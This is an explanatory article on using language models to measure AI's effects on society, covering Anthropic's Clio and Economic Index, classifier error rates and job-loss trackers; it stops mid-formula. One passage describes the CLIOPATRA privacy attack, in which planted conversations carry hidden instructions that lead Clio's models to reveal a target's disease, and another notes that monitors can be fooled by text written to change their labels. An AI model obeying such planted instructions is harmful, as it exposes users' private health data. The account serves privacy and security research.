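# Using AI systems to monitor society-wide effects of AI deployment

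## Proposals to use AI to watch what AI does to society

AI monitoring of society is the use of AI systems, usually large language models, to measure AI's effects on society, for example on jobs, published text and public safety. Companies, universities and international bodies already do some of it. They use models to sort chatbot conversations by topic, score occupations by how much of the work AI could do, estimate how many web pages AI wrote, and find reports of AI failures in the news. Stanford's AI Economic Indicators build on occupation scores of this kind.

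Here, an AI monitor is an AI system that classifies or summarises data to measure an effect of AI on society. The watched system is the one whose use or effects the monitor measures, and it may be a closely related model or even the same one. A society-wide effect is a change visible across many people or institutions, such as falling employment in an occupation or a general shift of patients from doctors to chatbots. A single case of a chatbot giving someone bad medical advice does not count.

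### Why the effects are hard to see while they happen

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the downstream consequences of AI as "diffuse and systemic" and neglected by researchers. In *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*, Jackson writes that AI may change society through a series of small shifts that nobody can confidently attribute to AI, and compares this difficulty to that of making sense of globalisation and social media as they spread.

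Employment could fall in the occupations where AI can do most of the work for reasons other than AI. *Research on AI and the labor market*, from the think tank Brookings, points out that these occupations may also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how well the work suits remote working, how much it depends on immigrants, and how much it suffers from tariffs. Any of these differences could produce the same fall. The result can also depend on which measure of AI a researcher picks.

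Official statistics are of limited help because governments designed them for other purposes. *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reviews the American ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys thousands of employers each month and publishes payroll counts by industry. AI is more likely to change particular occupations, which are spread across many industries. Counts by occupation exist, but each estimate combines three years of survey answers. None of these series records why a job disappeared. The list of occupations is also updated slowly. Data scientists got their own category only in 2018, and the next revision should come into use in 2028.

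The Census Bureau now asks businesses whether AI is raising or lowering their headcount, but an older survey suggests that employers' answers may miss much of the effect. From 2004 to 2011, employers involved in mass layoffs told the government that they were shedding about 11,000 workers a year because work was moving abroad. Later analyses of trade patterns linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The figures are not fully comparable, since the survey counted only layoffs that led to at least 50 unemployment claims, but employers' ignorance probably explains part of the gap. A firm that loses customers to a cheaper rival may never learn how the rival lowered its prices. Employers' motives can also distort their answers, since some blame AI for layoffs to look innovative and others keep quiet about it to avoid alarming their staff.

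Congress attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget telling the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on jobs, and in the spring nine senators from both parties pressed for better data, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). Better surveys are one way to get that data. The proposals below instead draw on usage records, incident reports and public text, and over time they give AI a larger role in reading these sources.

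### The proposals, from 2021 to 2026

Proposals to monitor AI's effects continuously came before proposals to use AI for the monitoring. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build the capacity for continuous monitoring. Governments at the time learned about AI mostly by occasionally convening experts, and deepfakes and commercial facial recognition had caught them off guard. Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time, as governments do with inflation. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST had tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests run continuously instead of occasionally,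 along with national records of harm and data on which economic tasks AI was taking over. Together, these would serve as an early warning system.

They thought governments could rely on what an ordinary customer could learn, and did not want them to have privileged access to company data. They did not propose that AI do the analysis. They also predicted that if governments did not act, private funders would pay for measurement schemes that served commercial interests. Clark's employer, the AI developer Anthropic, now publishes statistics on how people use its models.

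In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose that governments combine records held by different parties, including AI companies. They argue that tests before release cannot fully predict a system's effects on society, because harm depends on who uses it and for what. The combined records would cover how much each sector and region uses AI and for what purposes, what has gone wrong, and social indicators such as employment and income gaps. A government could then compare the volume of AI use in each region with that region's economy, though this would need care because regions that adopt AI early also differ in other ways. As a precedent, they cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which links population-level data on a medicine to the observations of individual doctors and can add a warning label or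 withdraw the product.

The same paper describes ways the data can be distorted. A company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it. People who agree to share their chat logs know that someone may read them, so the logs are not a representative sample of what people type in private. The paper mentions the use of AI only briefly, noting that developers already screen conversations for misuse, usually by highly automated means, which has the advantage that few employees need to see the logs.

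In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as institutions cease to depend on human labour and thought. Ordinary indicators could miss this shift altogether, and brisk GDP growth could hide it. They therefore call for new measures, including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems; the share of widely consumed content that people create; and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still follow it.

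Such numbers would be easier to collect than to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems in question have no external reference point, and they leave open where the dangerous thresholds lie. Legislation can also grow more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that once AI systems run much of government, human review of their decisions may itself depend on more AI, a difficulty that applies to every AI monitor.

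By then the subject was on the international research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed tracing usage patterns among its topics, as a way to learn about AI's impacts. The 2026 edition also calls for ways to verify oversight that developers have handed to AI.

Of these proposals, *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, would give the most work to AI. It describes a forecasting tool that takes a loose question ("How good will UK AI be in 2 years?"), turns it into several precise ones, looks up how often comparable things have happened, searches for other evidence and returns probabilities. It also describes a system for automated open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from public material. The system keeps a database of facts and earlier inferences about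 organisations, matches each news story against it, and gives the reader a page on likely motives and hidden factors. Both tools are general-purpose, but Forethought wants them partly because of the speed of AI progress and the risk of gradual disempowerment, which it thinks people would otherwise find very hard to notice.

The sketches come with warnings. Current models are unevenly calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 70 percent chance do not reliably happen 70 percent of the time, and past frequencies often help least with the questions that matter most. A model can easily use public sources to generate a plausible theory of what a company or government is doing, and sometimes nobody outside can establish whether it is right. If many people rely on theories presented with too much confidence, they will make bad decisions. Hidden information makes this worse, because the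 analysis would be most useful where the people involved conceal the most, and they have more reason to disclose selectively once they know that software is examining every disclosure. Forethought still guesses, without much confidence, that the tools would do more good than harm, and recommends publishing where they perform well and where they perform badly. This remedy suits forecasting, where events eventually settle the question, better than the study of slow social change, where it may never be possible to tell whether an answer was right.

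### The argument from speed

The case for AI monitors, spelled out, runs like this:

1. AI and its uses change faster than human institutions can follow.
2. Much of the evidence about the effects sits in more text than human analysts can read.
3. Language models can process that text accurately enough to measure the effects.
4. People will therefore find problems while they can still correct them.

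The first three steps are empirical, but the last is only partly so because it depends on what institutions do with a warning and on someone's judgment about what counts as a problem.

The evidence on the pace of AI is good. Bengio and colleagues report that revenues from the most capable models grew by over 400 percent in a year. But revenue is evidence of adoption, and the effects on society could come years after adoption.

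One person reading a million conversations at a minute each would need about 16,700 hours, or some eight years of full-time work, but estimating how often something common occurs takes only a sample. A random sample of 1,000 conversations gives an estimate to within about three percentage points, and one person can read it in a few days. Human reading becomes impractical when the behaviour is rare, since something found in one conversation in 10,000 will most likely not appear in the sample at all, or when somebody wants a separate figure for every occupation, region and week. AI monitors have an advantage in these cases. They also protect users' privacy, because fewer strangers, or none, read their conversations.

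Whether models are accurate enough has no general answer. It depends on the category, and somebody has to test it each time.

Bengio and colleagues cite an encouraging sign that monitoring could find problems early. Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed posts on the online forum r/ChatGPT and found that talk of attachment and emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before journalists broke the story. That is a useful lead, but the comparison with the news is possible only in hindsight, once one knows which topic mattered. A monitor running at the time would have had to pick emotional dependence out of everything else that was rising on the forum. Someone would then have had to act on the finding, and Whittlestone and Clark say that a natural way for their own scheme to fail is for the measurement body never to quite connect with the right parts of government.

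### How a language model becomes a measuring instrument

Suppose a health ministry wants to know what share of chatbot conversations show emotional dependence. It first defines emotional dependence as turning to the chatbot in place of other people, or being distressed at the thought of losing it. Staff put this definition into a prompt, the written instruction given to a model, and the model labels each conversation yes or no. A program counts the yeses. People who have not seen the model's answers then label some of the same conversations, and staff compare their labels with the model's. A model used this way is a classifier, a system that sorts items into categories.

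Here are ten invented conversations with both sets of labels.

| Conversation | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Since the divorce you're the only one I talk to" | yes | yes |
| 2. User describes panic during an outage of the chatbot | yes | yes |
| 3. User has dropped his friends because the chatbot "gets" him | yes | yes |
| 4. User jokes that nobody else picks up at 3 a.m. any more | yes | no |
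| 5. Novelist wants a monologue for a character who loves a robot | no | yes |
| 6. Help with a tax form | no | no |
| 7. A recipe for lentils | no | no |
| 8. A broken spreadsheet formula | no | no |
| 9. Warm thanks for a travel plan | no | no |
| 10. Attachment theory, explained for an exam | no | no |

If the human labels are right, four of the ten conversations have the property, so the prevalence, or true share, is 40 percent. The model caught three of those four, so its sensitivity is 75 percent. It wrongly flagged the novelist's conversation, one of the six without the property, so its false positive rate is about 17 percent.

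The model also said yes four times in all. The ministry's headline figure would be exactly right, although two of the ten labels are wrong, because the missed joke and the false alarm cancel out. This is luck. In general the share that a classifier flags is

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

and the two kinds of error balance only at one particular prevalence. Say that dependence falls to 10 percent of conversations while the model's error rates stay the same. The model will now flag 22.5 percent, and the ministry will see a much gentler decline than the real one. At a prevalence of 1 percent it gets worse. Out of 1,000 conversations the model would flag about 173, of which seven or eight would be genuine. Many of the harms that people most want to monitor are rare, so even a modest false positive rate can swamp the count.

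The human labels may also be wrong. Two careful readers could disagree about the joke in conversation 4, and with only four positive cases, changing one label shifts the sensitivity a lot. A reliable check needs hundreds of labelled conversations, and the ministry has to repeat it because users' language changes and the developer may replace the model.

Even an accurate percentage would not by itself measure an effect on society. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that raw counts of AI incidents mix together how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Similarly, if more lonely people start using chatbots, the share of dependent conversations will rise even if the chatbots have made nobody lonelier. The ministry would need evidence from outside the conversations to tell whether chatbots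 are making people lonelier or more lonely people are using them. Stein and colleagues give this reason for linking usage data to other records.

These objections apply to any classifier, but AI monitors face three more. First, the checking can be circular, because people who rely on AI to establish that an AI monitor is reliable have assumed what they needed to show. Second, errors can be correlated. If the monitor and the system it watches, or two monitors, make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Third, the monitor can be manipulated, because a person or AI system that expects a model to process a text can write the text to change the label.

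## How Anthropic's Clio and Economic Index turn conversations into statistics

Anthropic holds records of millions of conversations with its Claude models. It built Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights) to study them. Claude reads the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, uses the same approach to estimate what kinds of work people bring to Claude. In both, the monitoring model belongs to the same family as the models it monitors.

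### From one conversation to a cluster

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) ran Clio on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and one of their examples shows each step. A user had pasted in a multiple-choice question, marked "(1 Point)", about the American colonists' grievances against England.

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of the conversation. A program can compute some, such as the number of turns. For others, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user's overall request is. It must keep to two sentences and leave out names, places and other proper nouns. In this example, it answered that the user wanted help with multiple-choice questions on the history of the colonies. That answer already omits the "(1 Point)", the best sign that this was a graded test.

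Another model turns the answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio treats each conversation's embedding as a point in 768-dimensional space and groups the points by k-means clustering. The analyst picks the number of groups, k, which can be in the thousands. The algorithm places k centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Anthropic keeps k secret because someone running a network of fake accounts could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice.

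A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 of the nearest ones outside it, so that the description shows how the cluster differs from its neighbors. The history question went into the cluster "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics". Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Claude also grades the descriptions for privacy, from 1 (points to an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information.

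Finally, Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. One level up, the example falls under multiple-choice questions on any subject. At the top, it falls under "Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development", so a user who may have been cheating on a test is counted with teachers preparing lessons.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, Anthropic can look for patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating, and removed them.

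Clio is much worse at finding rare behaviour than common behaviour, though rare behaviour is also what people miss when they read a small sample by hand. A single case of extreme misuse does not form a cluster, and if it did, Clio would remove the cluster for being below the minimum size. For its own safety investigations, but not for the published statistics, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts.

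### How accurate Clio is

Reviewers compared Claude's summaries with 200 real conversations, 100 chosen at random and 100 that safety software had flagged as possibly harmful. The summaries were accurate for 93 percent of the random conversations and 98 percent of the flagged ones. Most mistakes came in long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. In a check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

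Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's full pipeline on 19,476 conversations that Claude had written on 20 assigned topics in 15 languages, so the correct topic of each was known. Clio put 94 percent under the right topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7 percent in Georgian to 95.4 percent in English. It fell to 84 percent on a second generated set, which covered 18 harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

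The 94 percent figure probably overstates Clio's accuracy on real conversations. Claude both wrote and sorted the test conversations, and text generated on an assigned topic is likely to be tidier than what people type. Clio was also given the 20 correct topics to choose from. When it had to create its own categories, it put a sizable share of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

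The review of real conversations is better evidence, but it covered only 100 random conversations. Of these, 93 were correct, so the true rate could be between about 86 and 97 percent. The accuracy figures also don't apply to everything Clio can measure. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which the original tests did not cover. Studies that reuse Clio's approach for such questions need their own validation.

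Tamkin and colleagues did test one judgement beyond topic, which was how concerning a conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude's ranking of the 200 conversations had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. They therefore treated Claude's scores as correct when they looked for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They found some convincing ones, such as the classifiers repeatedly flagging CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But this comparison cannot reveal a kind of harm that Claude and the classifiers both overlook.

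### How the Economic Index counts work

The Economic Index matches each conversation to a task from O*NET, the US government's database of what people in each occupation do. For instance, a request to fix a program might match a task listed for software developers. The March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, matched computer and mathematical occupations. It also reports that in about 49 percent of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had been done with Claude at some point.

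Claude also sorts the conversations by how the user works with it. Two patterns count as automation, in which the user delegates the task. In the directive pattern, the user gives an instruction ("translate this document") and takes the result. In a feedback loop, the user also adds a correction or two ("make it more casual"). Task iteration, validation and learning count as augmentation, in which the user and Claude collaborate. The two categories are hard to separate. For example, going back and forth with Claude over an email could be a feedback loop, which is automation, or task iteration, which is augmentation.

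Since its January 2026 edition, the index has included what Anthropic (2026) calls economic primitives. Claude produces these by answering set questions about each transcript, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether the conversation succeeded. The January edition used a sample of 2 million conversations, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). In March, Anthropic reported that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about five percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was three to four points after Anthropic adjusted for the task and, in the fullest version, also for the model, kind of use and country. People may get better at using AI with practice. But Claude was grading its own conversations, and the same gap would appear if it gives higher marks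 to well-written prompts regardless of what the user got out of them.

The newest edition, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, samples conversations every day instead of drawing on a single week. In mid-November, the index's web page was still marked as last updated on June 26. The June edition groups ordinary chats with those in Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude does with less supervision. Personal use made up about 35 percent of these conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends. A new classifier labels what each conversation produced. The most common outputs were explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent).

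Anthropic also compared these conversations with those in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Claude's autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a scale from 1 to 5, and about two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when asking for the same kind of output. Someone producing a blog post in chat or Cowork typically went through 13 rounds of exchange with Claude, while the typical Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. A user who switches products could therefore move from augmentation to automation while still producing the same kind of output.

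### What changed between editions, and why

November 2025 and February 2026 are the best months to compare because the editions covering them report the same measures for Claude.ai. The augmentation figures come from PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, and the others come from Anthropic's March edition.

| Claude.ai | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
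| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Augmentation | 52% | 53% |
| Average US hourly wage for the tasks | $49.30 | $47.90 |

Changes in Anthropic's products explain part of the fall in the first row. Programmers were moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which sends requests to Claude through the API, the interface for other software. This moved coding work from the Claude.ai figures to the API figures. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, and the index labels each one as a separate task. Coding therefore spread across more task categories in the API data, even if programmers were asking for the same things as before. The loss of coding lowered the average wage for tasks on Claude.ai, as did a rise in simple questions about sport and the weather.

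Anthropic attributes some of the drop in coursework to students in several countries being on winter break. Having fewer students would also raise every other share, but not enough to explain the rise in personal use. If coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent and everything else kept its proportions, personal use would rise from 35 to about 38 percent, but it reached 42 percent. Anthropic also says that more casual users signed up from about February, which would account for the rest.

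A change in the classifier is harder to rule out. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of business use through the API was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. By the March edition, the API share had fallen sharply. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how the index classifies workflows, but that explanation does not appear in the main text of Anthropic's report. The growth of Claude Code within the API data could also have changed the figure.

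Changing the model that classifies conversations can have the same effect. Tamkin and colleagues planned in 2024 to keep moving Clio to the latest version of Claude. Suppose that the true share of augmentation is 52 percent in both periods. With a classifier that has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, the measured share would be 51.6 percent. With a replacement whose rates are 92 and 11 percent, it would be 53.1 percent, a bigger rise than the one in the table. Running the old and new classifiers on the same sample would show how much of a measured change came from the switch.

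The June figures also shouldn't be added to the table. Personal use appears to fall from 42 percent in February to about 39 percent in June, when each day of the June week is weighted equally, but Anthropic changed both its sampling and the way it groups its products in between. The new sampling should make future comparisons easier. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, just before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so in an edition based on one week in April, a temporary rise could have looked like a trend.

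### What the index cannot see

The index describes Claude users, and people may use other chatbots differently. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the public collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, coding made up 15 to 25 percent of conversations in both, as it did on Claude.ai. But many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and LMSYS users more often tested what the models could and would do. If programmers switch to Claude from a rival, the index will show more coding even if they use no more AI than before.

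The index also does not identify the user. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users and linked about 9,700 respondents to records of their sessions. Managers made up 23 percent of the respondents, but only 4 percent of sessions matched management tasks. Managers presumably ask Claude for help with other tasks, which the index counts under other occupations. The survey's respondents are not representative of the public either. About 30 percent worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of employed Americans, and only 12 percent were women.

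Conversation logs also don't record what users do with Claude's output. If Claude drafts an email, the log is the same whether the user sends it to a thousand customers or deletes it unread. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's fundamental limits and recommend combining Clio with surveys and studies of real-world impact.

The gap is especially wide for employment. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. Chat logs don't show the vacancies that a company never advertises. The interviews share the weaknesses of employer surveys, but the interviewers could ask about hiring directly. Anthropic nevertheless uses data from the index in its measure of how exposed each job is to AI. In the June edition, it accepts that Claude's impact will ultimately show up in economic aggregates such as employment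 and productivity as well as in its usage logs.

### Whether the summaries leak private information

In Clio's original privacy test, Claude acted as the auditor and judged that about 10 percent of 5,000 raw conversations contained private information, as did 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor had scored 98 percent on 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details. These results are good evidence about accidental leaks, but little evidence about leaks that someone deliberately causes by planting conversations.

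Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a privacy attack on a local copy of Clio. They mixed real conversations from WildChat with invented medical ones, each mentioning a user's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. To do this, the attacker added conversations containing hidden instructions for the models inside Clio, so that a published description would reveal the disease. The attack extracted the disease for up to 65 percent of targets, and almost none of the extracted answers were wrong. Automated privacy auditing missed major leaks. In a dataset of 100,000 conversations, the attack worked on fewer targets but was just as precise.

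An attacker could not expect this success rate against Claude's actual users. In the experiments, the target's conversation was always in the data, and the attacker had a list of possible diseases to search for. Anthropic analyses only a random sample of conversations. If it samples one in a hundred, an attack on a particular conversation will fail at least 99 times out of 100. Still, someone who discusses the same illness with Claude every week is more likely to appear in the sample, and Anthropic raised its sampling rate for the June edition of the index.

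Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic. The company commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring measures including better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a separate audit, for which it had given researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from a set of finished clusters. The researchers identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

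The audit did not test the attack in *CLIOPATRA* because the Imperial researchers worked only from finished clusters. Anthropic considered planting conversations impractical because an outsider would not know the research question or the sampling dates, and the conversations would have to be selected by random sampling and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the outside researchers Anthropic has begun to admit, or their acquaintances, could know a study's design in advance. They are right that an audit cannot show resistance to an attack that nobody tried. But random sampling still makes the attack expensive and unreliable, even for someone who knows the study's design.

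*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured a simpler kind of leak. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations, planted unique strings such as fake email addresses in many of them, and clustered the conversations by their words. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and using software to delete anything resembling an address or phone number together reduced the leaks to zero.

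Neither figure applies to Clio, whose models are instructed to describe conversations without identifying details. The zero is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the deletion software already had patterns for the strings Mehta had planted. More usefully, he found that the protection cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The lost clusters were the small ones, where unusual uses of AI are most likely to appear.

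### Why outsiders cannot check the figures

Outsiders can't check how Claude labelled the conversations because Anthropic doesn't publish them. By Claude's estimate, about one in ten contains private information, so publishing them would expose many people. Anthropic also has commercial reasons for secrecy, since competitors could learn about its customers from usage data.

In spring 2026 Anthropic tried an intermediate arrangement in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups received clusters and percentages but no conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, dangerous information, company secrets and accuracy, but had no other say in the findings. It altered or withheld less than 5 percent of the clusters in each study and told the researchers why. The groups controlled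 the questions and conclusions, though Anthropic had chosen the groups and Claude still answered their questions about the conversations.

The Stanford group reported that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Readers who think Claude labels too many tasks "consequential" can't check the conversations themselves.

The wording of a question can also distort the answers, and Anthropic says these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Its own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because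 it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had made them misleading.

The appendix to the pilot describes several other biases. When Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Roughly 10 percent of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to estimate how common something is, and to use the clusters only to learn what each category contains.

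METR's study of time savings depends on Claude's guesses about how long a task would have taken without AI. METR compared such guesses with recorded times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two were correlated. This supports using the guesses to tell long tasks from short ones, but it is weaker support for any estimate of the hours saved, because the correlation would be just as high if Claude always guessed twice the true time.

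Annamalai and colleagues doubt that more filters will protect users and want formal privacy guarantees. The best-known kind, differential privacy, adds randomness so that the published result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply to written descriptions. Even if it worked, it could not be used to check whether Claude had labelled the conversations correctly.

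To find that out, somebody independent of Anthropic would have to read some of the conversations. Statistical agencies let approved researchers work with confidential tax and census records under strict supervision, and an auditor could label a few hundred randomly chosen conversations under similar rules. Users would then have to accept a stranger reading what they had typed. Asking their permission first would be fairer, but those who agreed would probably not be typical. Stein and colleagues described the same problem with donated chat logs.

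## Job-loss trackers built on AI exposure scores

Several attempts to detect AI's effect on employment also use Anthropic's usage statistics. Employers often cannot explain why jobs disappeared, so researchers sort occupations by exposure score, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already doing. They check whether workers in exposed occupations are faring worse than other workers. The employment data come from benefit claims, payrolls and household surveys, all collected without AI, but the exposure scores are based partly or wholly on language models' judgements.

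In June 2026, California launched its AI-Unemployment Tracker, which the California Policy Lab at the University of California built with the state's Employment Development Department. The same month, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the AI Economic Indicators, a free website with three dashboards. Two cover AI adoption and signs of an AI-driven economic takeoff. The third, the Canaries Dashboard, tracks employment monthly using records from the payroll company ADP. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, had published their own exposure measure in March and applied it to the Current Population Survey, the federal government's monthly household survey.

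| | Employment data (no AI) | Exposure scores | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's tracker | Unemployment insurance claims | What AI could do; what people use Claude for | People, with ChatGPT breaking ties; Claude |
| Stanford's Canaries study | ADP payrolls | What AI could do; what people use Claude for | GPT-4; Claude |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Household survey | Both combined in one score | Not specified for the first part; Claude for the second |

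### How an occupation gets its score

Californians who apply for unemployment insurance pick an occupation from a drop-down list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses that choice to give each claim a score for potential AI exposure and another for observed exposure. It calls the top quarter of scores "high" and counts the claims in each group every month. The high group includes customer service representatives and software developers, while the low group includes truck drivers and nursing assistants.

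The potential scores come from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Eloundou and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and academia. They rated 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance. Hyman and colleagues illustrate this with casino cashiers, who exchange chips for money. If these cashiers had three equally important tasks, recording sales (1), executing sales (0.5) and logging phone calls (0), their score would be 0.5.

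Hyman and colleagues report that people made these ratings and ChatGPT settled disagreements. The Stanford researchers use ratings by GPT-4. Massenkoff and McCrory use the same team's scores but do not specify in their main article who or what made them. Each rating is a judgement about how long a task would take, not a measurement of how long somebody takes to do it with and without AI. The ratings also refer to the language models of early 2023.

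Observed exposure comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses Claude to match conversations to tasks. For each occupation, California adds up the shares of Claude conversations that involve its tasks, splitting a task's share when several occupations have that task. The resulting score measures an occupation's use of Claude relative to other occupations, so if programmers doubled their use while everyone else's stayed the same, every other occupation's score would fall.

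Massenkoff and McCrory's score is closer to an absolute measure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and Claude's logs contain enough work-related use of it. Tasks that Claude fully automates get full weight, and tasks that people do together with Claude get half. An occupation whose workers spend 40 percent of their time on automated tasks and 20 percent on shared ones therefore scores 50 percent. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group score only 33 percent, although they would score 94 percent on the feasibility ratings alone.

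### How far the scores agree

Across occupations, Hyman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between potential and observed exposure, which means that one score accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to 0.63 when they counted the share of an occupation's tasks with any Claude use. Telephone operators have a potential score of 89.5 percent, but almost none of the recorded Claude use involves their tasks. The share of California's claims that came from low-exposure occupations also depends on the score. From 2023 to 2025, it was about 30 percent by the potential measure and 13 percent by the observed one.

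Some of this disagreement is legitimate because the two scores measure different things. AI may well be able to speed up authorising drug refills, as Eloundou and colleagues judged, even though Massenkoff and McCrory never observed Claude doing it. Massenkoff and McCrory also report that 97 percent of Claude use falls on tasks rated 0.5 or 1. This suggests that people rarely use Claude for tasks the raters thought impossible, but it doesn't show whether the many unused tasks rated feasible really are.

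Agreement can also come from shared inputs. All these scores use the government's O*NET task lists, and Massenkoff and McCrory's also includes the feasibility ratings. Hyman and colleagues reran their statewide analysis with this newer measure and again found no break in the trend. The rerun adds data on more recent use of Claude, but it would repeat any mistake in the original ratings.

A better test would compare the scores with later outcomes. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 0.6 points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034. They found no such relationship for the feasibility ratings alone. But the projections are themselves forecasts, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that past ones were little more accurate than extending the existing trend. They also cite an earlier attempt to score jobs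 by how easily firms could move them abroad. It classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily ten years later.

### What wrong scores do to the result

Suppose employment falls by 10 percent in occupations that are truly exposed to AI and stays level in the others. A tracker with perfect scores would show a gap of 10 points. Now suppose 20 percent of the workers in the "exposed" group are not exposed, and 20 percent of those in the "unexposed" group are exposed. Employment falls by 8 percent in the first group, because a fifth of its workers are unaffected, and by 2 percent in the second, so the tracker shows a gap of 6 points.

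In general, if m1 is the share of the "exposed" group that is not exposed and m2 is the share of the "unexposed" group that is,

observed gap = true gap × (1 − m1 − m2)

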